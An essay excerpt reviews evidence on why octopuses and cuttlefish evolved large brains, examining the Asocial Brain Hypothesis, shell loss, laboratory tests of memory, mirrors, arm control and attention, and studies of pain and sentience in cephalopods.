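According to the Asocial Brain Hypothesis, rich and complex habitats can select for large brains in animals that learn alone. It comes from the mathematical model that Muthukrishna and colleagues built to explain the growth of brains in humans and other primates. The model is about learning of any kind, so the knowledge in an animal's brain may concern rivals but may equally concern food or predators. It starts from three assumptions:

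- A larger brain is costly, so other things being equal it lowers an animal's chances of surviving and reproducing.
- A larger brain can hold more useful knowledge.
- Useful knowledge helps an animal to survive or to have more offspring.

Each individual in the simulated version of the model has a brain of size b and an amount of knowledge a, with

0 ≤ a ≤ b

In the simulation, an animal with a large brain has room for knowledge but still has to acquire it. The simulation begins with 50 groups of ten animals that have small brains, know nothing and can learn only by themselves. In each generation, the young learn either alone or from their parent. Some then get a second period of learning, when they can also copy knowledgeable older members of their group. Some animals then move between groups. Whether each animal survives depends on its brain size and knowledge, and the survivors reproduce.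 Brain size and the tendency to learn from others evolve.

Brain size depends on how much knowledge helps an animal in its environment. Suppose, hypothetically, that a slightly larger brain uses 10 extra calories a day. On a reef full of crabs hidden in crevices, the extra learning it allows might bring in 15 calories a day, so selection favours the larger brain. In deep water with little to find, it might bring in only 5, so selection favours the smaller one. This calculation does not include any effect of other members of the species.

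In social animals, the model produces a feedback loop. Animals with larger brains know more, so more of them survive and groups grow. Larger groups give the young more individuals to learn from, which makes a large brain still more valuable. Brain size and group size therefore become correlated, as they are in primates, even if the animals do not use their brains to keep track of relationships. This makes the correlation that inspired the social brain hypothesis weaker evidence for it than it seems, and weaker still as evidence that primates needed large brains to model other minds.

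Under most of the conditions that Basava and colleagues simulated, animals learned mainly on their own, and some still evolved large brains. The researchers predict that in such species, brain size should increase with the richness of the habitat and the range of things an animal can do. It should have a weak, absent or even negative relationship with sociality, because a solitary learner gains nothing from knowledgeable neighbours. Larger brains should not go with a longer youth either, since learning alone is inefficient and the animal does better to start using what it knows.

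African mole-rats seem to fit the prediction about sociality. They live in similar habitats, but some species are strictly solitary and others form colonies almost like those of ants. The solitary species have larger brains and more neurons. Inference's correspondents point out that nobody has tested whether these species also have a shorter youth, as the model implies. The solitary species also differ in body size, which complicates the comparison. Among reptiles, solitary species have larger brains than social ones, which contradicts the social brain hypothesis, but relative brain size does not increase with habitat complexity, as the asocial hypothesis predicts it should.

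The prediction about sociality is also very easy to satisfy. Only a clearly positive relationship would count against it, and a small or noisy dataset is unlikely to show a clear relationship of any kind. The prediction about habitat is harder to satisfy, but it also follows from older ecological theories.

### The test on cephalopods

Basava and colleagues registered their predictions in advance and tested them on coleoid cephalopods. They read 3,933 papers and recorded 115 variables for the 79 species with comparable measurements of adult brains. They had complete data only for habitat, depth and sociality. They defined brain size as the volume of the central nervous system, including the large lobes behind the eyes that process vision. They corrected for body length and ancestry, repeating the main analyses with 100 possible family trees. They also controlled for how intensively biologists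 had studied each species when that could bias the result.

For each relationship, the Bayesian analysis gives a best estimate and an interval that has a 95 percent probability of containing the true value, if the statistical model is correct. The researchers converted brain volume to a logarithmic scale and measured it in standard deviations. An estimate of 0.58 for seafloor habitat means that species living on or near the seafloor had brains 0.58 standard deviations larger than those of open-water species of the same body size.

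| Predictor of brain size | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Seafloor rather than open water | 0.58 | 0.08 to 1.07 |
| Greater minimum depth | −0.17 | −0.28 to −0.04 |
| Greater maximum depth | −0.10 | −0.26 to 0.04 |
| Gregarious, all 79 species | −0.26 | −0.60 to 0.17 |
| Gregarious, 54 squid and cuttlefish species only | −0.24 | −0.76 to 0.25 |
| Tolerant of others (11 species) | 0.37 | −0.02 to 0.79 |
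| Broader diet | 0.02 | −0.20 to 0.25 |
| More groups of predators | 0.08 | −0.11 to 0.27 |
| More kinds of defence | −0.04 | −0.25 to 0.23 |
| More kinds of foraging | −0.06 | −0.30 to 0.18 |

Species on the seafloor and in shallower water tend to have larger brains, as the Asocial Brain Hypothesis predicts if these habitats are richer in food and more varied. Gregarious species do not tend to have larger brains. The interval for sociality extends to 0.17, so a small positive relationship remains possible, but one as strong as the estimate for habitat is very unlikely. The analysis of squid and cuttlefish alone is important because no octopus or close relative of octopuses counted as gregarious, so the negative estimate for sociality might otherwise have reflected only the large brains of octopuses.

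The main reason to doubt the result on sociality is the tolerant species, which sometimes gather outside the breeding season, form pairs or put up with close neighbours in the laboratory. The researchers counted them as solitary in the main analysis. Giving them their own category hardly changed the estimate for gregarious species, at −0.21, but the tolerant species appeared to have larger brains than the solitary ones. There are only 11 tolerant species, they are tolerant in quite different ways, and the interval just includes zero. Still, the social brain hypothesis would predict this pattern if mutual tolerance allows animals to deal with one another as individuals and swimming in an anonymous school does not.

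In LSE's *New research finds ecological factors, not social behaviour, explain brain size* (2026), Muthukrishna describes the model's prediction of a second path to large brains and says that "the data fit." They fit for habitat, depth and sociality, but not for behaviour. If solitary animals evolve large brains to store more knowledge, species with larger brains should have more ways of hunting and defending themselves, but the estimated associations of brain size with both are close to zero. This result is hard to interpret because biologists have observed most of these cephalopods so little. The better-recorded measures of learning, such as classical conditioning, were available for only seven or eight species. Without evidence on behaviour, an essential step in the proposed explanation remains untested in cephalopods.

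Basava and colleagues interpret their data cautiously. The 79 species are about a tenth of all living coleoids, and most have only a single brain measurement. The coding is coarse, particularly for predators and diet. They do not claim that rich habitats caused brains to grow. Cephalopods that already had large brains may have been able to move into more complex habitats, or both habitat and brain size may depend on some other trait.

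Brain volume is also a debatable measure for octopuses, because most of their neurons are outside the brain. Brains of similar volume can also be structured differently. Ponte, Taite and colleagues (2021), in *Cerebrotypes in Cephalopods*, sorted 52 species into ten clusters by the relative sizes of their brain regions. Octopuses, for instance, have larger lobes for controlling the arms and learning by touch than squid and cuttlefish do. The researchers suspect that way of life helped shape these differences, along with ancestry and development, but they could include fewer than 30 species when they accounted for ancestry.

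The statistics may matter less to the argument from solitary animals than the fact that octopuses have large brains. The comparison explains differences among coleoids, few if any of which have the lasting relationships that later versions of the social brain hypothesis emphasise, so it cannot show whether such relationships would have made cephalopod brains larger. But if octopuses are about as solitary as most biologists think, their large brains are a counterexample to the claim that only animals with complex relationships evolve large brains.

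### Losing the shell

Amodio and colleagues explain these brains historically. Around 530 million years ago, some snail-like molluscs began to use their shells for buoyancy. Arms and a centralised brain appeared at about the same time, judging by the nautilus, the only living cephalopod that still has an external shell. Then, around 275 million years ago, the ancestors of cuttlefish and squid enclosed the shell within their bodies, and those of octopuses lost it. Without an external shell, these animals could move into many new habitats and reach food in crevices, but they were also much easier for predators to eat. Both changes would have favoured flexible behaviour.

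The same event could explain why clever cephalopods die so young. An animal likely to be eaten soon does better to reproduce early than to invest in a long life. Nautiluses, by contrast, can live for 20 years and breed repeatedly. Vampire squid, which live at depths where predators are scarce, also breed more than once. These cases support the link between predators and short lives better than the link between predators and intelligence.

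Sea slugs are an obvious objection, because several groups also lost their shells and none evolved a large brain. Many rely on camouflage or poison instead. Amodio and colleagues reply that cephalopods already had fairly large and complex brains when they lost the shell, so evolving larger ones was an easier solution for them than for slugs. Mollo, Amodeo and Ghiselin (2019) argued in *Can Intelligence Gradually Evolve in a Shell?* that the ancestors of coleoids must have become intelligent before losing the shell, because soft, defenceless animals would have died out before intelligence could evolve.

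Schnell, Ostojic and Fiorito reply in *Shell Loss in Cephalopods* that intelligence did not have to appear suddenly and that other defences need not have come first. This seems right if the shell shrank gradually, since each small loss of protection could then favour a small improvement in behaviour. But much of the brain growth came before the loss, as already conceded in the reply to the sea-slug objection. That earlier growth needs its own explanation, and Amodio and colleagues suggest the demands of controlling arms and navigating in open water.

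The comparison of 79 species can test this history only indirectly, because it includes no cephalopods with external shells. If predators drove brain growth, one might expect species with more kinds of predator to have larger brains. Basava and colleagues found at most a weak tendency of this kind, somewhat stronger on the seafloor (0.24, with an interval from −0.10 to 0.54). But the number of predator groups is a poor measure of how often an animal is attacked. Predation may also have been important in the distant past without explaining differences between living species.

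If the shell-loss account is correct, it weakens the social brain hypothesis but may also weaken premise B, because the ancestors of octopuses would have had to evade watchful predators for some 275 million years. But they may not have needed to track a predator's attention, since an animal can match its background or flee from a large shape without representing what the predator perceives. Amodio and colleagues also suspect that mating created some selective pressure for intelligence in cephalopods, because one that misjudges a potential mate may be eaten. They recommend testing whether cephalopods attribute mental states to predators, mating rivals and the fish they sometimes hunt alongside. Such tests would provide much more direct evidence about B than any measurement of brain size.

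## Laboratory tests of thinking and body control in octopuses and cuttlefish

Experiments show what an octopus or cuttlefish can do more directly than brain volume does. In most of the informative ones, an animal works alone for food, so they can't show whether it understands other minds. They are still relevant to the social theories because some test abilities that concern the animal itself, such as holding back a strike or keeping track of an arm. Using an attention schema, a model of its own attention, would be another such ability. If solitary animals model their own bodies or perceptions to control what they do, they could plausibly model their own attention for the same reason.

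### Self-control and memory

In *Cuttlefish exert self-control in a delay of gratification task* (2021), Alexandra Schnell and colleagues gave common cuttlefish a version of the marshmallow test, in which psychologists offer a child one marshmallow now or two later. Each cuttlefish could eat a piece of king prawn from one chamber immediately, or wait for a second chamber to open and eat a live grass shrimp, which cuttlefish prefer. As soon as it approached one chamber, the researchers removed the food from the other. The delay started at 10 seconds and increased in steps of 10. All six animals waited for the shrimp, and their longest waits ranged from 50 to 130 seconds. Two more cuttlefish refused to take part, according to the University of Cambridge's *Cuttlefish show their intelligence by snubbing sub-standard snacks*.

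Nicola Clayton, the paper's senior author, says that self-control requires understanding that avoiding temptation now might lead to something better later. The experiment does not show that cuttlefish understand this, because over many trials a cuttlefish could learn that the shrimp disappears when it approaches the prawn and that the shrimp's chamber opens when it waits. Holding back for two minutes would still be impressive, but it would not require the cuttlefish to imagine a future meal.

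The researchers suggest that this self-control is a by-product of camouflage. Cuttlefish spend long periods motionless on the sea bed to avoid predators and come out only briefly to feed, so they may benefit from striking only at good prey. This explanation does not involve social life. Cuttlefish are useful here because the vertebrates tested earlier face similar social and ecological pressures, so the effects of the two are hard to separate. The cuttlefish that waited longest also did best in a learning task in which the reward switched from one coloured marker to another. With only six animals, one or two unusual individuals could produce such a correlation.

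In *Evidence of episodic-like memory in cuttlefish* (2013), Christelle Jozet-Alves and colleagues tested whether cuttlefish remember particular meals. The animals found crab at one marked place in the tank and shrimp, which they preferred, at another. When they came back after one hour, only the crab was available again, but after three hours the shrimp was too. The best choice was therefore the crab's place after one hour and the shrimp's place after three. The cuttlefish learned this in about 21 trials, according to *Unruly octopuses are the rule* (Poncet, Desnous and colleagues, 2022). In the test itself, the two places changed every day, so a cuttlefish had to remember what it had eaten that day, where, and how long ago.

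In *Episodic-like memory is preserved with age in cuttlefish*, Schnell, Clayton and colleagues (2021) used nearly the same task to compare six cuttlefish aged 10 to 12 months with six that were almost two years old and close to death. They put the prey into the water only after an animal had chosen a place, so the animal could not use sight or smell to find the right one. The two groups did equally well, though the older animals were quicker to reach the target of eight correct choices out of ten.

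When people remember an event, they often feel they are reliving it. Researchers call the cuttlefish's ability "episodic-like" because they can't tell whether cuttlefish have a similar experience. The task does not seem to require one. A cuttlefish could, for instance, judge how long ago it ate by how much its memory of the meal has weakened. *Episodic-like memory in a simulation of cuttlefish behavior* (2025), a preprint, describes a fairly simple computer model of memory that reproduces the original result. Such a program has at most objective awareness of past meals.

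Octopuses did much worse. Poncet and colleagues gave seven common octopuses an easier version of the task, in which the two foods stayed in the same places every day. Three octopuses had 40 trials each and never got eight out of ten right. The other four had up to 80 trials each, and only one, a female called Teddy, succeeded. This is weak evidence that she had learned the rule, because an octopus guessing at random would have roughly a 70 percent chance of getting eight out of ten right at some point in 80 trials. But Teddy then passed the full test, in which the places changed daily and the target was ten out of twelve, which is considerably harder to reach by luck. The others relied more on simple habits, such as returning to the same pot day after day.

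Poncet and colleagues had expected this difference because of how the animals feed. Cuttlefish hunt moving prey, often in the open, so they benefit from knowing when prey will have returned to a good patch. Octopuses can shelter in crevices and eat a lot of shellfish that stay in place. If the explanation is right, differences in diet and danger can produce quite different memory abilities in two mostly solitary animals.

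### Remembering having seen or smelled something

Memory for how an animal learned something is closer to self-modelling. In *Cuttlefish retrieve whether they smelt or saw a previously encountered item*, Billard, Clayton and Jozet-Alves (2020) trained nine young cuttlefish to approach one panel after seeing a crab in a glass tube, a second after smelling crab in the water, and a third after neither. The researchers lowered a tube into the tank and poured in a beaker of seawater every time, so their movements gave no clue. After an average of 56 training trials, they introduced a delay between the crab and the panels and removed the third panel. All nine cuttlefish chose correctly after one hour, and eight did after three.

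When the researchers used a shrimp instead of a crab, only five animals chose correctly after one hour and three after three hours, about what guessing would produce. The animals had apparently learned something about crabs rather than a general rule about seeing and smelling. Billard and colleagues therefore trained six cuttlefish, including five of the original nine, with crabs, fish and shrimp. These animals applied the rule to new foods, and all five that took the final test chose correctly after three hours, which would happen by guessing one time in 32.

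Billard and colleagues think that the cuttlefish remembered their own sensations. This would be awareness-like modelling, because the animals would be representing their own perceptual state. But they could have passed the test, even with a new food, by remembering only facts about the tank, such as "something was in the tube" or "something was in the water". They could also have chosen a panel while the food was still present and then remembered only the panel.

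The researchers raise another possibility, that the cuttlefish chose whichever panel matched the sense they had used most recently. They propose letting an animal see one item and smell another, then testing its memory of only one. This would be a better experiment, but it would not rule out that cuttlefish remember what happened in the tank rather than what they perceived. To test that, researchers would need to vary what the cuttlefish perceives while keeping the tank the same, perhaps by presenting prey so faintly that the cuttlefish sometimes misses it.

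### Finding a crab with a mirror

Kieseler, Maechler and colleagues (2026), in *Octopus bimaculoides can learn to utilize a mirror to localize a reward*, trained three wild-caught California two-spot octopuses to find a live crab using a mirror. They hid the crab in a jar on one side of a tank, where the octopus could see it only in a mirror on the other side, so the octopus had to turn away from the reflection to reach the crab. At first all three octopuses went to the reflection. They learned to go to the jar without touching the mirror first after 10 to 12 trials.

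In the main test, the octopus started in a small chamber against the back wall of the tank, facing a mirror that covered the tank's whole width. The researchers projected a moving image of a crab onto the back wall, to the left or right of the chamber. The chamber's sides blocked the octopus's direct view of the image. The octopus earned a live crab by moving to the correct side of the back wall. The researchers used an image to rule out help from smell and vibrations, and nobody was in the room during a trial to give the octopus hints.

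The octopuses chose the correct side in 22 of 30 trials, or 73 percent. Depending on the statistical test, guessing would produce a result this good about 1 to 5 percent of the time. These figures exclude trials in which the octopus touched the mirror. Including those trials lowered the average success rate to 69 percent, still better than chance. One octopus chose the right-hand side in seven of its eight trials, but side preferences alone would rarely have produced the overall score. The scorers knew where the crab was, which is a weakness, though they agreed on every trial and the criterion left little room for judgement.

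Dartmouth's *Study Shows Octopuses’ Impressive Ability to Navigate Space* (2026) presents this as the first demonstration that invertebrates can use mirrors to find prey. It is less clear how they do it. They may simply have learned to match places in the mirror with places in the tank. Kieseler and colleagues think that an internal map of the tank explains the results better. Their strongest evidence is probably how the octopuses handled a change between training and testing. In training, the crab and its reflection were on opposite sides of the tank, but in the test they were on the same side. An octopus that had learned to go to the side opposite the reflection would have chosen wrongly. All three chose correctly on their first test trial, although three guessing animals would have a one in eight chance of doing the same.

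The octopuses also climbed over the side of the chamber in 59 percent of their correct trials, so in those trials they can't have swum towards the reflection and then noticed the projected crab on the way out. But they could still have followed a simple rule of heading for the side where they saw the crab and keeping away from the mirror. Two mirrors joined at a right angle would distinguish between the explanations, because they would show a crab on the octopus's left as if it were on its right. An octopus that followed the rule would keep going to the wrong side until it learned a new rule. Kieseler and colleagues accept that their experiment can't settle the question and recommend tests with new arrangements of mirrors.

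Finding prey with a mirror also doesn't show that an animal recognises itself in it. In a 1989 study by Daniel Povinelli, Asian elephants used mirrors to find hidden food but showed no sign of recognising themselves. To test for self-recognition, researchers usually mark an animal where it can see the mark only in a mirror, then observe whether it examines that part of its body. Kieseler first wondered whether octopuses could pass this test, according to Science News' *Crabs can’t hide from an octopus with a mirror*.

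In 2022, Piero Amodio and Graziano Fiorito published a preliminary attempt to adapt the mark test to the common octopus. Kieseler and colleagues cite it as a protocol that makes further research possible, and they treat self-recognition in octopuses as an open question. One difficulty is that an octopus can reach most of its body with its arms, so it might find a mark by touch without using the mirror. A clear success would be only weak evidence about Prinz's import theory of the self, because recognising one's body in a mirror requires less than thinking of oneself as a subject of experience.

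### Predicting the effects of one's own movements

Whenever an animal moves, it changes what it senses. When people turn their eyes, the image of the room sweeps across the retina, yet the room seems to stay still. If they gently push the side of one eye with a finger, the room seems to jump. The usual explanation involves an efference copy, which is a copy of the command that the brain sends to the muscles. The brain uses the copy to predict how the movement will change the image, and then discounts that change. A push with a finger involves no command to the eye muscles, so the brain has no prediction to subtract. In a simplified form,

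change in the world = change sensed − change predicted from the command

Suppose an octopus turns its eye, which should shift the image of everything in front of it by 10 degrees. If the image of a crab shifts by 12 degrees, the extra 2 degrees come from the crab's own movement. If the image of a rock shifts by 10 degrees, the rock has not moved. Without some way to correct for its own eye movement, the octopus could mistake the rock for prey.

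Efference copies are useful to any animal that moves and senses at the same time, whether it lives alone or in a group. They are a very limited form of self-modelling, because a prediction may concern a single movement and last a fraction of a second. The body schema is more general, because the brain can use it to plan many different movements. Graziano also based the idea of the attention schema on it, so finding a body schema in octopuses would be the closest thing to a precedent for an attention schema in them.

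### Controlling soft arms

A few joint angles describe the position of a human arm, but each of an octopus's eight arms can bend, stretch and twist almost anywhere along its length. The zoologist Martin Wells argued that an octopus would need a special system to filter and combine the sensory information about its arms, and that there was no evidence of such a system in any soft-bodied animal. Experiments seemed to support him, because octopuses consistently failed tasks in which they had to combine what they saw with knowledge of where an arm was.

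The motor cortex of mammals contains a rough map of the body, in which neighbouring patches of tissue control neighbouring parts. In 2009, Letizia Zullo and colleagues found no clear map of this kind in the octopus's higher motor centres. This also seemed to fit the view that octopuses lack a body schema, but it does not show that they do. A brain could represent the positions of the arms without arranging them in order, just as a spreadsheet can store the locations of cities without being laid out like a map.

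In *Octopus vulgaris uses visual information to determine the location of its arm* (2011), Gutnick, Byrne and colleagues built a maze that an octopus had to solve with a single arm. A visual mark showed which of the maze's three compartments was the goal, and common octopuses learned to guide the arm there. The researchers concluded that an octopus can combine what it sees with information from the arm about the arm's location.

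Some of what octopuses do with their arms can be explained more simply. Byrne, Kuba and colleagues (2006), in *Octopus arm choice is strongly influenced by eye use*, found that an octopus usually touches an object with an arm that lies in a direct line between the object and the eye it is using. It could choose an arm this way without knowing much about where its arms are. This rule does not explain how an octopus steers the arm to one of three compartments, but the brain might do this by sending one complete command at the start, which the arm would then carry out with little further guidance.

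Gutnick and colleagues suspected that the movement was too complicated to be controlled by a single command at the start. The NeuroDojo blog post *hand hand hand hand hand hand hand hand* (2011) suggested testing this by letting the octopus see the food only briefly, or by moving the food once the arm had entered the maze. If the octopus corrected its reach after the food moved, a single initial command could not explain the movement.

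Gutnick, Zullo and colleagues (2020), in *Use of Peripheral Sensory Information for Central Nervous Control of Arm Movement*, tested whether the brain uses information from the arm itself. Octopuses learned to choose the correct branch of a two-branch maze using either the arm's sense of its own movement or what the arm touched. OIST's *Do octopuses’ arms have a mind of their own?*, an account by the Okinawa institute where some of the researchers worked, reports that octopuses that had learned either kind of maze could also solve it with arms they had not used before. Most of an octopus's neurons are in its arms, so each arm might have learned the task by itself, but these arms had no chance to do so, and the brain must therefore have made the knowledge available to them.

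These results are good evidence that the brain receives information from individual arms and uses it to control them. They do not quite establish a body schema. Just as a thermostat reacts to the current temperature without a model of the house, an octopus might steer an arm by responding to signals as they arrive, without a model of its body.

Illusions can provide better evidence because they show an animal treating its body as something other than what it is. In the rubber-hand illusion, a researcher strokes a person's hidden hand and a visible rubber hand at the same time, and many people begin to feel that the rubber hand is their own. *Rubber arm illusion in octopus* (Kawashima and Ikeda, 2025) reports a similar effect in the plain-body octopus. The researchers hid one of the octopus's arms behind a partition and left a fake arm made of soft gel in view. According to *Freaky 'Rubber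 Hand' Illusion' Works on Octopuses, Too*, Briefly's digest of a magazine article, they stroked both arms together for about eight seconds, then stroked only the fake one. Six octopuses reacted defensively, for example by changing colour or trying to escape. Kloosterman's *Octopus falls for the rubber arm trick* adds that the researchers pinched the fake arm.

The effect occurred only when the fake arm resembled a real one, so a tendency to flee whenever something nearby gets pinched seems unlikely to be the whole explanation. The octopuses may also have learned, while the researchers stroked both arms, that a touch they saw on the gel arm went with a touch they felt, and so expected to feel the pinch. That would mean octopuses quickly connect what they see happening to an arm-like object with what they feel in their own bodies, which is already part of what a body schema does. Godfrey-Smith,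 quoted in Smithsonian Magazine's *Octopuses fall for the rubber hand illusion just like humans*, thinks the result suggests "quite a rich body image".

Kawashima and Ikeda go further and claim that the octopus experiences ownership of its arms, which they call a fundamental aspect of self-consciousness. People in rubber-hand experiments can report that the hand feels like theirs, but the octopuses showed only that they would protect the gel arm. A brain could classify an object as part of the body, and defend it, without any feeling of ownership. Still, an octopus has nonsocial reasons to represent its own body, since it has to move eight arms and protect them from predators.

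### Selective attention

An animal can have an attention schema only if it has attention to model. Much of the evidence about attention in octopuses and cuttlefish comes from experiments designed for other purposes. While waiting for the shrimp, for example, the cuttlefish sometimes turned away from the prawn. In Live Science's *Cuttlefish show self-control, pass 'marshmallow test'*, Schnell said it looked as if they were distracting themselves from temptation, as chimpanzees, jays, parrots and dogs do. If so, cuttlefish can direct their attention to help reach a goal. But they spent most of the time looking at both foods. Researchers could test Schnell's interpretation by checking whether a cuttlefish waits longer when it turns away, or when a screen hides the prawn.

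*False memories in cuttlefish* (Poncet, Billard and colleagues, 2024) provides another hint. The researchers showed 15 cuttlefish three tubes with different patterns, one containing a shrimp, one a crab and one nothing. Later they turned the tubes so that only the patterns were visible, and tried to make the animals misremember by presenting the shrimp's tube next to the empty one. An hour later, the cuttlefish chose between the empty tube and the crab's. Only 7 of 14 chose the crab's tube, compared with 12 of 15 when they had not seen the misleading pair. When the researchers added the smell of shrimp to the misleading pair, however, 10 of 14 chose the crab's tube.

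The researchers had noticed that some cuttlefish, on smelling shrimp, positioned themselves in front of the shrimp's tube and ignored the empty one. They suggest that the smell narrowed the animals' attention, which protected them from confusion. This is plausible, but the smell changed the result by only three choices, which could easily be chance. Even the difference between 7 of 14 and 12 of 15 was not statistically significant in their direct comparison (p = 0.066), so it is not certain that the cuttlefish formed false memories at all.

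Both observations also involve cuttlefish moving their bodies to face one thing and not another. Graziano and Webb would probably not consider this enough for awareness. Turning away from a prawn is more flexible than a frog's turn towards whatever stands out, but the two researchers would look for attention that can shift without movement. The mirror experiment does not show this either. The octopuses learned not to approach the reflection, but they had to keep attending to it to locate the crab, so the experiment demonstrates control of action more than control of attention.

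An experiment like the one in which a dot drew people's attention to one side of a screen could provide more direct evidence. A researcher could train a cuttlefish to strike at a target on the left or right, and briefly flash a light on one side before the target appears. If the cuttlefish keeps its eyes and body still between the flash and the target, but strikes faster when the target is on the side of the light, its attention has probably shifted without any movement. The researcher could then make the light predict a target on the opposite side. People learn to shift their attention away from such a cue only when they are aware of it. A cuttlefish that learned to do this would show flexible control of attention, and the later version of attention schema theory predicts awareness only in animals with that control.

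Even that would not demonstrate an internal model, just as steering an arm does not demonstrate a body schema. Researchers would need something like a rubber-arm illusion for attention, in which the animal acted on a mistaken representation of what it was attending to. No cephalopod experiment has come close to this. The arm experiments make it likely that octopuses represent some of their own bodily states to control their movements, and this function does not depend on other octopuses. A defender of the later theory can reasonably expect attention to work the same way. But Carruthers and Picciuto can also accept these results, since they already allow for skilful behaviour without awareness.

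## Evidence that cephalopods have experiences, and the doubts about it

The experiments on memory, mirrors and arms show that octopuses and cuttlefish take in a lot of information and use it well, which is objective awareness. They do not show that it feels like anything to be an octopus. To support premise A, the claim that the animal is aware, researchers look for behaviours or brain features, called markers, that they take as evidence of awareness in an animal that cannot report it.

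### Choosing a marker

Most markers come from research on humans. Researchers find something that people can do with a stimulus only when they say they are aware of it, such as learning that a tone predicts a puff of air a second later, and then test whether an animal can do it too. How much a pass should change anyone's mind depends on how likely an unaware animal would be to pass:

odds of awareness after a pass = odds before × P(pass if aware) / P(pass if unaware)

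Suppose someone gives octopuses an even chance of being aware, and thinks an aware octopus is four times as likely to pass a test as an unaware one. If octopuses pass, the odds that they are aware rise to 4 to 1, or 80 percent. On Carruthers and Picciuto's account, however, an animal without awareness would perceive and act just as skilfully. Anyone who accepts that account will think aware and unaware octopuses equally likely to pass almost any test, so a pass will not change their view.

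The choice of a marker for experience can settle the dispute about social theories in advance. A solitary animal will tend to fail a test of mindreading, and octopuses will probably pass a test of flexible learning, but any conclusion about experience drawn from either result would depend mainly on the theory that supplied the marker.

Testing what people can and cannot do with stimuli they report not perceiving helps researchers choose markers of awareness, because the tests do not require a theory of what awareness is. But the participants all belong to a social species, so the tests cannot show whether an ability that goes with awareness in humans also goes with it in a lineage that never had to understand other minds.

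### Pain in a pygmy octopus

An animal can react to an injury without feeling it. Nociception, the detection of harmful stimuli, can trigger a reflex by itself, as when a hand pulls back from a hot stove before the pain starts. Pain adds an unpleasant feeling that people want to stop. Crook (2021), in *Behavioral and neurophysiological evidence suggests affective pain experience in octopus*, looked for this emotional side of pain using a method developed for mammals.

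Crook let Bock's pygmy octopuses explore a box with spotted walls at one end and striped walls at the other, and software recorded which end each octopus preferred. The next day, she lightly sedated each octopus, injected salt water into one arm, and shut the animal for 20 minutes in the end it liked less. She then sedated it again, injected the neighbouring arm with either dilute acetic acid or more salt water, and kept it for 20 minutes in the end it had preferred. Five or six hours later, she let it explore the whole box again. The eight octopuses that had received acid avoided the end they had originally preferred (p = 0.003). The seven that had received only salt water showed no clear change (p = 0.19).

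In a second experiment, the octopuses received acid or salt water before going into their preferred end. Crook then injected the same spot with lidocaine, a local anaesthetic, and moved them to the other end. The octopuses that had received acid came to prefer the end where they had been under lidocaine (p = 0.005), but those that had received salt water did not (p = 0.51). Lidocaine is therefore not pleasant in itself for an octopus. Crook concluded that the octopuses that had received acid found it rewarding because it relieved ongoing pain.

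A simpler explanation for the change of preference is that the octopuses in the acid group may have been avoiding the end of the box where they had been hurt, rather than seeking the relief they had felt in the other end. They had spent 20 minutes hurt there, and the first experiment showed that this is enough to drive them away from a place. A group given acid and then salt water instead of lidocaine would show whether the anaesthetic made a difference.

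The octopuses' treatment of the wound is better evidence that lidocaine worked. Every octopus with acid in its arm groomed the spot with its beak for the whole 20 minutes and removed a small patch of skin. None removed skin after lidocaine, and octopuses injected with salt water groomed briefly or not at all. In earlier studies, octopuses groomed for a long time after a pinch or a cut but never stripped the skin, so their response seems to depend on the kind of injury. Crook suggests that stripping the skin may have evolved to let out venom, since octopuses hunt prey that can sting.

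The arms have so many neurons that they might have responded to the acid without sending signals to the brain. To check, Crook recorded activity in the nerves that connect the arms to the brain, using tissue from octopuses she had killed. Acid produced activity in these nerves for more than 30 minutes, and lidocaine quickly stopped it. The recordings show that a lasting signal travels from the arm toward the brain, but they don't show what the brain does with it.

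A withdrawal reflex cannot explain why an octopus avoids a striped wall hours later. Crook told Scientific American, in *Octopus ‘Teachers’ Demonstrate They Feel Emotional Pain*, that for an octopus to pass this test, "there’s a lot of conscious processing that has to happen". Her claim is stronger than her evidence, because the octopus needs only a signal that something is bad, a memory of where it was at the time, and a tendency to stay away from that place, all of which a simple computer program could have.

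Doubters can also point out that people learn some things unconsciously. *In Search of the Origins of Consciousness*, a review of a book on learning and awareness, cites experiments in which people learned to fear stimuli they did not consciously perceive. But in experiments of this kind, people do feel the electric shock that makes them afraid and are unaware only of the warning that precedes it. These experiments show that an octopus might learn about a striped wall without consciously seeing it, but they don't show that it could learn from an injury without feeling pain.

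If octopuses feel lasting pain, that is hard to reconcile with at least one social explanation. Some biologists have suggested that such pain is useful mainly in social species, where an injured animal can get help from its group. An injured octopus has nobody to help it, and resting takes up valuable time in its short life. Crook leaves open why pain would have evolved in octopuses.

### Eight criteria for sentience

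No single experiment can establish pain, so researchers combine several kinds of evidence. Birch, Burn and colleagues (2021), in *Review of the Evidence of Sentience in Cephalopod Molluscs and Decapod Crustaceans*, drew on more than 300 studies to advise the British government on animal welfare law. By sentience they mean the capacity to have feelings, including pleasure, hunger and warmth as well as pain. They rated their confidence that each group of animals meets eight criteria:

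| Criterion | Octopuses | Cuttlefish | Squid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has nociceptors, cells that detect harmful stimuli | Very high | High | High |
| Has brain regions that integrate information | Very high | Very high | Very high |
| Has connections between the two | High | High | High |
| Responds differently to injury after anaesthetics or painkillers | High | Low | Low |
| Weighs threats against rewards | Medium | Medium | Medium |
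| Protects itself flexibly from injury and threats | Very high | Medium | Low |
| Learns associations, beyond getting used to a stimulus or more sensitive to it | Very high | Very high | High |
| Values anaesthetics or painkillers when injured | High | Low | Low |

The reviewers count high or very high confidence on at least seven criteria as very strong evidence of sentience, on five or six as strong evidence, and on three or four as substantial evidence. The evidence is therefore very strong for octopuses and substantial for cuttlefish and squid, which reach that level of confidence on four criteria each. A low rating means only that the evidence is thin. The reviewers found no convincing evidence that any group fails a criterion, but they had chosen animals that already seemed likely to be sentient.

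The scheme counts the criteria as though each provided separate evidence. In her foreword to the review, Nicola Clayton asks whether the two criteria about painkillers tend to go together, and notes that an animal could learn simple associations without being sentient. Crook's experiments alone bear on both painkiller criteria and on self-protection, so one influential study may explain much of the difference between octopuses and cuttlefish. The total is better as a summary of what biologists have looked for and found than as a measure of how probable sentience is.

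None of the eight criteria mentions other animals, so the scheme does not exclude solitary species. It also does not simply assume a nonsocial theory, since Birch and his co-reviewers say that no criterion is conclusive and that an animal without feelings could easily have nociceptors.

Octopuses, like many vertebrates, have two stages of sleep. Pophale, Shimizu and colleagues (2023), in *Wake-like skin patterning and neural activity during octopus sleep*, found that octopuses alternate between quiet sleep and bouts of active sleep lasting about a minute. During active sleep, their brain activity and skin patterns resemble those of an octopus that is awake. People often report dreams when woken from the more active stage of their own sleep. The similarity doesn't show that octopuses dream, because a sleeping brain could rehearse skin patterns or strengthen memories without any experience.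 The finding is interesting mainly because octopuses and vertebrates, whose brains are very different, seem to have evolved a similar pattern of sleep separately.

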